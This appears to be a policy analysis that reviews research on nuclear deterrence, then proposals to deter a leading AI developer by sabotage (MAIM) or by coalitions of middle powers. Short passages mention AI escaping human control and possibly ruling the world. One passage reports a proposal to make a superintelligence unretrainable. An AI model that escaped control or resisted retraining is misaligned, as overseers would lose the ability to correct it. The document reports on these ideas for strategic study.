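If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a weak state has less to fear from nuclear blackmail than the difference in arsenals suggests, but it also has little hope of using nuclear weapons to make a stronger state give something back. According to the more recent *Threading the Needle* (2025), nuclear superiority plays a small role, helping a state under pressure that has weak conventional forces but far more nuclear weapons than its opponent. Such a state often threatens to escalate only as a last resort, and its opponent believes the threat because of the nuclear imbalance. France never had this advantage over the Soviet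 Union, and North Korea does not have it over the United States. According to the study, states will also rarely have a chance to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent successfully with conventional forces, which is better for both France and North Korea.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies still disagree because nuclear crises follow different logics. An average over all of them changes with the cases, statistical model and coding a researcher chooses, and an average that mixes Cuba in 1962 with the Congo in 1964 may not describe either crisis.

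### Non-nuclear states that fight nuclear ones

The threat of enormous damage does not always keep states without nuclear weapons from fighting states that have them. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) counts 16 wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. In 2000, eight of the world's roughly 190 states had nuclear weapons, which makes about 1,500 pairs with one nuclear member and more than 16,000 with none. By this rough measure, war was nearly ten times as common in the mixed pairs. This doesn't mean that nuclear weapons cause wars, because nuclear states include the most active military powers and some of the bitterest rivals, while most other pairs, such as Bolivia and Finland, have nothing to fight over.

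Only some of the 16 wars were failures of deterrence. The 1999 war with Serbia was a failure of compellence, because Serbia refused American demands but did not attack the United States. China's attack on American troops in Korea in 1950 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 are better examples of failed deterrence. Avey argues that the weaker side in such wars took the other's nuclear weapons into account and tried to limit its actions so that using them would not be worthwhile. Egypt and Syria, for instance, attacked mainly to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967.

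Avey argues that a militarily weak state has more freedom to fight a nuclear power, because the nuclear power can respond with conventional forces. A militarily strong state has to be more careful, because it might leave the nuclear power with no option but nuclear weapons. Avey therefore expects wars against nuclear powers mostly where the nuclear power also has much stronger conventional forces.

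This is encouraging for a weak nuclear state, because its most dangerous opponents have the stronger armies and so should have to be the most careful. But Avey studied opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could, so firing first was riskier for France.

Recent wars have tested how far such restraint goes. In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region, and in June 2025 its drones damaged bombers that Russia could use to deliver nuclear weapons. Avey expects that nuclear states in wars like this will not face major threats to their territory, their most important military assets or their regime. Ukraine attacked Russian territory and important military assets but never came close to overthrowing the government, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. A state with a huge nuclear arsenal is evidently still open to serious attacks if its opponent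 thinks it will use those weapons only to survive.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller compared pairs of states over many years, including years of peace. Earlier research had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Estimates this extreme usually arise when the data contain almost no wars of the relevant kind. Bell and Miller used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference. They also found that pairs with one nuclear state were no more likely than others to fight a war but had more low-level conflict, apparently because states take on wider interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

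A finding of no significant difference doesn't show that nuclear weapons make no difference. Suppose a pair of serious rivals fights a war about once a century. In 200 years of observations, added up across all pairs, a researcher would expect two wars. If only one occurred, nuclear weapons might have halved the risk of war, or the rivals might have been lucky.

### How a state plans to use its weapons

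These studies all treat nuclear states as similar except in the size or survivability of their arsenals. Vipin Narang (2013), in *What Does It Take to Deter?*, compared how the smaller nuclear powers planned to use their weapons. Some, such as Israel in its early nuclear years, mainly hoped that threatening to use them would bring a superpower to their aid. China and India planned to retaliate after a nuclear attack. France and Pakistan prepared to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional invasion. Narang found that only preparing for first use clearly deterred conventional attacks, and that merely having nuclear weapons deterred little.

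This supports the emphasis on credibility and a clear trigger. Under the Chinese approach, a state promises nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack, so an enemy who attacks with tanks has less reason to expect a nuclear response than one who faces France's final warning.

But the result depends heavily on two countries, France and Pakistan. Nobody attacked France, but American and German armies stood between it and the Soviet Union. Pakistan's record looked better when Narang was writing than it does now. India kept its forces on its own side of the line in Kashmir in 1999 and did not invade in 2002, but it bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck several more in May 2025. Readiness to fire first may still deter an invasion, but it has not deterred air and missile strikes. Weapons that commanders can use quickly in a conventional war are also harder to protect against accidents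 and unauthorised use.

An alliance may provide some of the same protection. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that states with a formal defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, but that stationing nuclear weapons on their territory did not measurably reduce the risk further. This offers some support for Macron's decision not to base warheads in partner countries, but less for the rest of his policy, because the benefit came from formal commitments and he has refused to give a rigid guarantee.

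### How often weaker sides win wars

A weak state can also hope to make an attack fail. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined roughly 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was far stronger in population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them overall, but its win rate fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 percent after 1950. Weaker sides did best when they avoided fighting the way the stronger side wanted, for example by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla war.

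Governments do not seem to treat the last figure as their own chance of winning, though an attacker that did would be much easier to deter. The record of weaker sides after 1950 was public, yet strong states kept invading weak ones, perhaps because each expected its own war to be an exception. Many of the weaker side's victories also came only after years of occupation. Vietnam outlasted the United States, but the prospect of this had not kept American troops out.

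### Attacks that nobody made

A successful threat leaves little evidence. Suppose strong states consider attacking weaker ones 100 times. In 80 cases, the weaker state's threat is convincing, and the strong state drops the idea without telling anyone. The other 20 become crises because the threat is doubtful or the prize is unusually valuable, and the weaker state gets its way in five of them. A researcher who studies only crises would conclude that the threat works 25 percent of the time, when it worked in 85 of the 100 cases. Kroenig's data begin with a crisis and Sechser and Fuhrmann's with a demand, so both leave out cases like the first 80.

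Bell and Miller count years of peace, which brings in cases that studies of crises miss, but also a great many in which nobody thought of attacking. If a researcher counts every quiet year as a success, deterrence looks far more reliable than it is.

States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley argues that this choice may bias the results even more than the choice of which crises to enter, because ambitious states and states in dangerous places are the most likely to build the weapons. People who hire bodyguards are probably attacked more often than people who don't, but the bodyguards don't cause the attacks. Similarly, nuclear weapons could prevent many attacks on their owners and still appear useless, because those states would otherwise have been attacked even more often than other states.

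Researchers can get closer to the answer by starting with states that had a serious quarrel, whether or not it led to a crisis, and checking which of them attacked. Narang's comparison partly does this. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines the related question of whether nuclear superiority affects who starts a crisis. It also cites historical research showing that governments have repeatedly tried to undermine their rivals' second-strike forces. Like Moscow's missile defences, these efforts are indirect evidence that governments took the threat of retaliation seriously.

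The only direct evidence comes from inside governments that considered an attack, such as American officials' accounts of North Korea in 1994 or Weizsäcker's letter about the Swiss tunnels. There are too few such records for statistical analysis, and governments are more likely to open their files on old crises than on current ones.

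## The proposal to deter a leading AI developer by threat of sabotage

A government with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be able to dominate every other state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that rivals would disable a project to gain such control before it succeeded. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff between two superpowers with second-strike forces. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their proposal mainly concerned the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and large AI industries, and a much weaker state would find it harder to make the same threat.

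### Why rivals would interfere

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning, which starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A state that began one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and perhaps find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use superintelligence peacefully. For now they could sabotage the project, because advanced AI depends on huge, expensive data centres and a fragile supply of chips.

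Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, and they propose rules to make it less dangerous. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI, giving the leader a chance to stop at each step. Governments would tell one another in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and learn to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They would also leave their projects somewhat exposed and eventually accept inspections. The standoff would only have to last some years, until governments can check each other's projects well enough to rely on agreements.

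### Taking the prize away

France threatened to punish an enemy for conquering it. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage the leader's AI project before it succeeded, so the threat is mainly one of denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In the cases covered so far, strong states took, or considered, such action against weaker states that were building a deterrent.

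Denial makes the threat more plausible, because a government that stops a project in time removes the danger to itself. The government may not have to admit responsibility, since a leading developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it.

However, denial gives the leader little to lose by trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, objected that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project its rivals destroy. Let m be the chance that sabotage stops a bid that would otherwise succeed. Let V be what the leader would gain by succeeding, compared with holding back, and F what it would lose by trying and failing, again compared with holding back. It holds back when

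m × F > (1 − m) × V

| Gain from success (V) | Loss from a failed bid (F) | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 25 | 50 | 33% |

If the leader would lose only some money and time in a failed bid, sabotage has to be almost certain to work for the threat to deter it. Sabotage can be less certain if rivals raise F by threatening further harm, which is punishment, or lower V by making restraint more attractive.

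### What outsiders can see

Rivals also have to know when to act. Hendrycks's clearest trigger is a recursion, in which thousands of AIs do research unaided. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that this is about as late as anyone could react. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence.) The leader could also approach that point in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, so there may never be an obvious point at which the leader's AIs go from assisting researchers to working autonomously.

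An earlier trigger would cover too much AI development, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whatever its developers built it for. Developers often cannot predict how capable a model will be or how much they will be able to improve it after training, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examined how hard it is to monitor AI development from abroad. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but better algorithms and training data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built for considerably less than leading American models cost. A breakthrough might also come faster than an intelligence service could confirm it, and the work is spread over many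 laboratories and sites. Spying can itself raise tension, because an agent well placed to check on a project is also well placed to steal from it.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's analysts recognise 90 percent of real bids but mistake 10 percent of ordinary projects for real bids. If they assessed 100 projects, they would flag, on average, 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. A leader that held back would still run a 10 percent risk of sabotage, which makes holding back less attractive.

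Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a trigger need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to find out exactly where the limit is. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. Talks could make the limits clearer, and if talks failed, a mild first attack would show the leader that it had crossed one. The French final warning had a similar purpose.

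The comparison with vaguer kinds of deterrence is limited because an AI leader's rivals might not see the act they want to deter. French presidents were vague about which acts they would answer, but everyone would have seen Soviet tanks cross the Rhine. Ambiguity cannot solve this detection problem. Inspections could, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because rivals need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could threaten something other than the AI project until the leader let inspectors in, but then they would be relying on punishment.

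### How much delay sabotage would cause

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. According to MIRI, developers could restore a damaged model from a saved version, and they would probably notice an attack on their machines before it reached most of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND commentators, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "isn't credible", because an attacker would face hundreds of targets with unreliable intelligence and no clear threshold for acting.

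Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if the leader continues. The leader would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know what it intended. They doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it understood how rivals would respond. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but in making it they concede that denial alone may not deter a leader who values the prize highly enough.

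The value of a delay depends on how far behind the saboteur is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. With that gap, sabotage that delayed the United States by eight months would have put China two months ahead. A state five years behind would still be more than four years behind after the same attack. It would gain time to negotiate or prepare, but no chance of catching up.

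Sabotage by a distant follower might still hurt the leader badly if another rival was close behind. British officials similarly hoped that damage to a few Soviet cities would leave Moscow behind Washington. A close rival raises F in the formula, because the leader could lose first place if its bid failed. But a close rival also gives the leader a reason not to hold back.

### Dispersal and hardening

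The leader could protect its project instead of abandoning it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its AI development, keep rivals guessing about its progress and commit to massive retaliation for any attack. Future developers might also spread their work over many sites or put data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat, and that protecting everything would take time and money that a competitor could put into research. They would treat a heavily protected project as evidence of hostile intentions.

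That evidence would be ambiguous, because a government worried about thieves or terrorists would also want better security. It is also hard to ask a leader to stay vulnerable when it cannot be sure that rivals will attack only a dangerous project. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller writes that a leader might prevent such attacks by protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals. He thinks most leaders would combine these, but a leader cannot make its projects as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure others.

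More recent work at RAND favours protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and recover. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint.

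Protecting an AI project from sabotage, if it works, rules out the milder forms first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are open to carefully designed deterrence as an alternative to racing, but they warn that rivals who could no longer sabotage a project would have only missile attacks left to threaten, a standoff they think would be unstable. Rivals can credibly threaten a cyberattack that slows a project, but this may not be enough to deter the developer. Threatening a nuclear power with a missile attack might be enough, but the threat is much less credible.

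### Pressure to act early

Rivals who expect only a short time to act have a reason to act before they are sure, because by the time they have better intelligence it might be too late. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack as soon as it thinks superintelligence is close, and so considers attacking first. The leader, meanwhile, is in a danger zone like Tirpitz's. It could try to get through sooner by working faster and in secret, but that would frighten its rivals more.

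Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even without MAIM, and that clear warnings and graduated responses should make panic less likely. They are right about the fear, but they also want governments to accept sabotage as a legitimate form of self-defence, which could make early attacks more likely if the warnings and inspections do not materialise. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. That difference discourages governments from attacking on weak evidence, and MAIM would reduce it.

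So far there is more theory than evidence about what governments would do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop an American project at all. It could let the Americans develop the technology first, steal what it could and try to make better use of it.

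The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that winning the race to AGI would bring as large an advantage as the competitors assume. He does not think AGI could give a state enough confidence to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to race or to sabotage. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still strike.

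### The reasons to race are reasons to attack

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually say that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and argue that the same advantage gives China a reason to stop an American project, if superintelligence would let the United States neutralise China's nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might risk a limited attack in the hope that it would not escalate into a wider war.

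Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a conflict. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the leader would have no need to beat it. The leader might hide its progress, which would be difficult with a project that uses so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals keep up with the leader if they can steal its work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

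Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The trust dilemma payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

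| What the two states do | Payoff in the trust dilemma | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. Inspections might provide enough confidence without any threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it is sure the other will hold back, because racing alone pays 4 and mutual restraint only 3. A threat of sabotage can change that. If rivals are more than 25 percent likely to reduce a lone racer's payoff to nothing, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average. Sabotage doesn't have to be nearly certain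 because mutual restraint already pays most of what racing alone could.

Official statements have mostly encouraged the opposite belief. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. American leaders who say the winner will take everything give Chinese leaders a reason to start racing, or to prepare to interfere. Mueller therefore advises the leading developer not to exaggerate what it could gain from AGI.

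### When the threatening state is much weaker

A weak state has more to fear from the leader's retaliation than a rival superpower does. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States might deter even China from sabotage, since American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose a state would lose 80 if the leader succeeded, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that, so it reduces the state's expected loss by 40. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, a rival superpower that can hit back might put the chance of retaliation at 20 percent and go ahead, since it would expect to lose only 20 from retaliation. A weak state that put the chance at 70 percent would hold back, since it would expect to lose 70.

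Mueller remarks that a state losing the AI race might be glad to lose its own project if the leader lost its project too. A state with no advanced project has one small advantage, since it would have no such project to lose. To deter it from sabotage, the leader would have to threaten its trade, armed forces or territory, though most leaders could do so easily.

But a state without a large AI industry has nothing to offer in return for the leader's restraint. The United States and China could each agree to stop if the other did, while such a state can only demand that someone else stop. If the leader complied, its main rival might go ahead. The threat would then fail on the fifth condition, that restraint leaves the stronger side tolerably safe, however good the saboteurs were. Proposals for middle powers to make such threats together face the same problem.

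Weak states can sometimes reach the leader's assets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These sites were commercial and close to Iran, and the war had already begun, so the attacks are little evidence of whether Iran could threaten a project inside the United States in peacetime. A state that lacks the means for cyberattacks or covert sabotage cannot begin with the milder steps that are supposed to keep MAIM under control. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

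Russia could make such a threat because it has a large nuclear arsenal, which most states that are behind in AI do not. A leader could also attack the states behind it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A weak state's own AI project could therefore invite an attack before it could protect the state. Fearon argues that even an enormous lead in arms production would not give a state much ability to conquer or coerce North Korea. If he is right, a weaker state with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike is in a better position. It could deter an invasion in the French way, by threatening unacceptable damage, without sabotaging the leader's data centres.

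## Whether a coalition of weaker states could deter an AI leader

### The leader's position in late 2026

American companies make the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Developers elsewhere are further back, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power acting alone can match either country. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sees the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on Washington for the best AI.

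The United States also depends on other countries for AI chips. As MIRI describes the supply chain, American companies design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The memory comes mainly from two Korean companies and one American one. ASML gets mirrors and lasers from Germany. Strategists call a supplier like ASML a chokepoint because customers cannot easily replace it, copy it or invent a way around it. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle cut off most of the leader's supply of new chips.

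Washington has been drawing such countries into its own bloc. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, in June (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). By August, American officials had drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026).

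### A treaty among middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that does not need the superpowers to join at first. It argues that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. A middle power can ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But the superpower might still lose control of its AI, and the middle power could do little to prevent that.

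Under the treaty, members would accept inspections of their own AI development. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack. Many governments would dispute this, since the UN Charter recognises self-defence if an armed attack "occurs".

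The treaty would specify in advance which acts bring which penalties, and all members would impose them together. This would make the response predictable and spread the leader's retaliation across the coalition. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so that the first governments to sign would not face a superpower alone. The drafters hope that membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually one superpower might join, which would severely weaken the others' position.

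On rough current figures, the European Union and India would together just meet both thresholds. They would have ASML, but not TSMC or the Korean memory makers. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would have far more of the chip industry and more than enough GDP, but only about 9 percent of the world's people. The thresholds therefore measure economic weight and legitimacy better than they measure the power to stop an AI project.

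Middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate on AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But cooperating to get better access to the leader's models is much easier than uniting to stop the leader.

Critics of the treaty point out that Washington could press members one by one until enough of them left. Europe faced the same problem of separate deals over tariffs. The drafters admit that their first version does not deal with it. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, but they rely more on members' conviction that even the best outcome of the race would end their independence, which would make them hard to buy off.

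Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments more reluctant to join. Governments in many countries would have to remain convinced of the danger after elections, and one that thought it remote could reasonably prefer guaranteed access to American AI. The United Arab Emirates has already made a similar choice. According to Chatham House, the country gave up its aim of full technological independence in return for privileged access, using its money and energy resources to get good terms.

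### What the Dutch monopoly was worth

ASML is probably the strongest chokepoint that any middle power controls. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their export talks from 2022 to 2024 to find out how much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China its immersion machines, which are less advanced than its best ones but still useful for making good chips.

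The Dutch controls took months to arrive, but the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay is weak evidence that the Dutch won a concession. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and the Dutch withdrew some of the export licences soon after Washington learned how many machines were going to China. The Americans could also have imposed the controls themselves under a rule covering foreign goods made with American technology, which one official called a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

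ASML itself depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines, which ASML builds under an American licence. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leader cannot replace what it supplies, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and could not force the middle power to give in by retaliating elsewhere, such as in finance or defence.

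The Dutch never made a threat, so the talks did not test one. The dispute was also about sales to China, not the survival of the Netherlands, and American officials may not like to recall fearing a small ally. Still, owning a chokepoint did not by itself make Washington cautious. A coalition would do better than the Netherlands alone, since the United States would struggle to replace Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory all at once.

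Winter-Levy is more optimistic about chokepoints and thinks they would help middle powers in almost any future. They would help most if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives. But Winter-Levy wants middle powers to use chokepoints to keep their access to AI. That is a smaller demand than asking the leader to stop, so a smaller threat might be enough.

### Bargaining with the leader, or joining it

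Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also advises middle powers to bargain. They would offer to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to the best American AI. If Washington refused, they would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Carrying out this threat would cost the coalition less than an embargo on both superpowers, because it would still have a large customer. But the sales would speed up China's AI development, which the treaty's drafters also want to stop, and Washington would probably treat them as a hostile act.

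Forethought worries that the United States might break the bargain once it no longer needed its allies. It suggests giving them switches that could disable American data centres, and advises them to keep nuclear second-strike forces. As a last safeguard, the United States would design its superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. To make that promise binding, Washington would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the AI. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard for anyone else to check.

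*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, would halt dangerous advances in AI but allow existing safe uses. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the superpowers themselves, the United States and China, would found the agreement, and other countries would join later. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. They would also ban training that used more than about a tenth of the computation behind GPT-4, a model from 2023. They could respond to anyone who tried to build superintelligence with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, limited military force.

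MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Churchill's with the Soviet Union. It argues that such coalitions exist to defeat a threat rather than deter it, because some powerful people will pursue superintelligence whatever the risks. The coalition would control nearly all advanced chips, and neither superpower would have to stop alone. But middle powers could not create it alone, because they would first have to persuade the United States and China, the two states they most want to restrain. The American and Chinese members of its council would also have to decide unanimously, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

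Another plan, written mainly for France, Britain and the EU, extends mutual sabotage between superpowers to many states. An international organisation would keep most of the world's AI computing power at a few remote sites. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch the chips off, and as a last resort a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site. The low threshold makes action more likely because a majority cannot protect a dangerous project, much as action is more likely when nuclear allies decide separately.

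The AI leader would first have to put its chips under this system. To persuade it, European governments would announce deliberately vague limits on AI development and enforce them with trade restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and eventually missile strikes on data centres. The plan's author expects the United States would not answer such a strike with nuclear weapons, partly because France could kill about 20 percent of Americans in return. That estimate assumes France could use its existing arsenal, but after an American first strike it might have only the submarines at sea left. The United States could also retaliate severely without nuclear weapons. The author is openly unsure whether the plan would do more good than harm.

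### Damage against the prize

The middle-power treaty's critics also argue that a leader that expects superintelligence within two to five years will accept enormous economic losses to get it. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, so it expects to gain 50. If it sees an 80 percent chance of an embargo that would cost it 20, it expects to lose 16 and goes ahead. At the same odds, the embargo would have to cost more than 62.5 to deter it.

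Adding a 5 percent risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 raises the expected loss by 50, to 66, and the leader holds back. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be to deter the leader, with the same embargo, as success becomes more likely.

| Leader's chance of success | Expected gain | Expected loss from the embargo | Risk of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 16 | More than 0.4% |
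| 50% | 50 | 16 | More than 3.4% |
| 90% | 90 | 16 | More than 7.4% |

The treaty's drafters accept that a superpower close to superintelligence might ignore even complete economic isolation, so they include a right of self-defence. They also think economic measures would slow the leader and give members time to prepare military measures. One drafter thinks the military measures would have a good chance of working.

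A leader that saw a 5 percent risk of losing control of its own AI, with losses as great as those from a war, would make the same calculation without anyone threatening it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that escaped human control might end up ruling the world. Convincing the leader of this danger could achieve as much as a nuclear threat, and much more safely. But the danger gives the leader a reason to hold back only if doing so would reduce it. A leader that expects a rival to build the same AI anyway may think that stopping would make little difference.

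### The other four conditions

Weaker states could retaliate with an embargo, which missiles cannot destroy, but the leader could still weaken it by winning over members or finding new suppliers. The leader would also keep the chips it already had. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, but this takes years. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner by withdrawing the engineers who work alongside its machines in customers' factories, but this would have little effect on computers already running in American data centres.

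A threat to stop selling chips is much easier to believe than a threat to bomb a city. But members that carried it out would still lose exports, and perhaps access to American AI, cloud services and military protection. Agreeing on penalties in advance would help. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help countries make binding commitments, which a coalition could use to make its threats more credible. But the leader would probably have the best AI for this, and might prefer to use it to make binding threats of its own.

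The treaty's written limits are clearer than a general warning against seeking dominance. But members would have to detect violations inside a country that had not accepted inspections. That would be at least as hard for them as for a rival superpower. They might also disagree about evidence that a single government would act on.

The coalition would struggle most to make restraint safe for the leader. An embargo on both superpowers would hurt the United States more, because American companies rely on the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean supply chain, while China has been unable to buy ASML's best machines since 2019 and is trying to build a supply chain of its own. If Washington stopped developing more powerful AI as a result, Beijing might overtake it. The coalition could prevent this only by getting China to stop as well, and it has less economic leverage over China.

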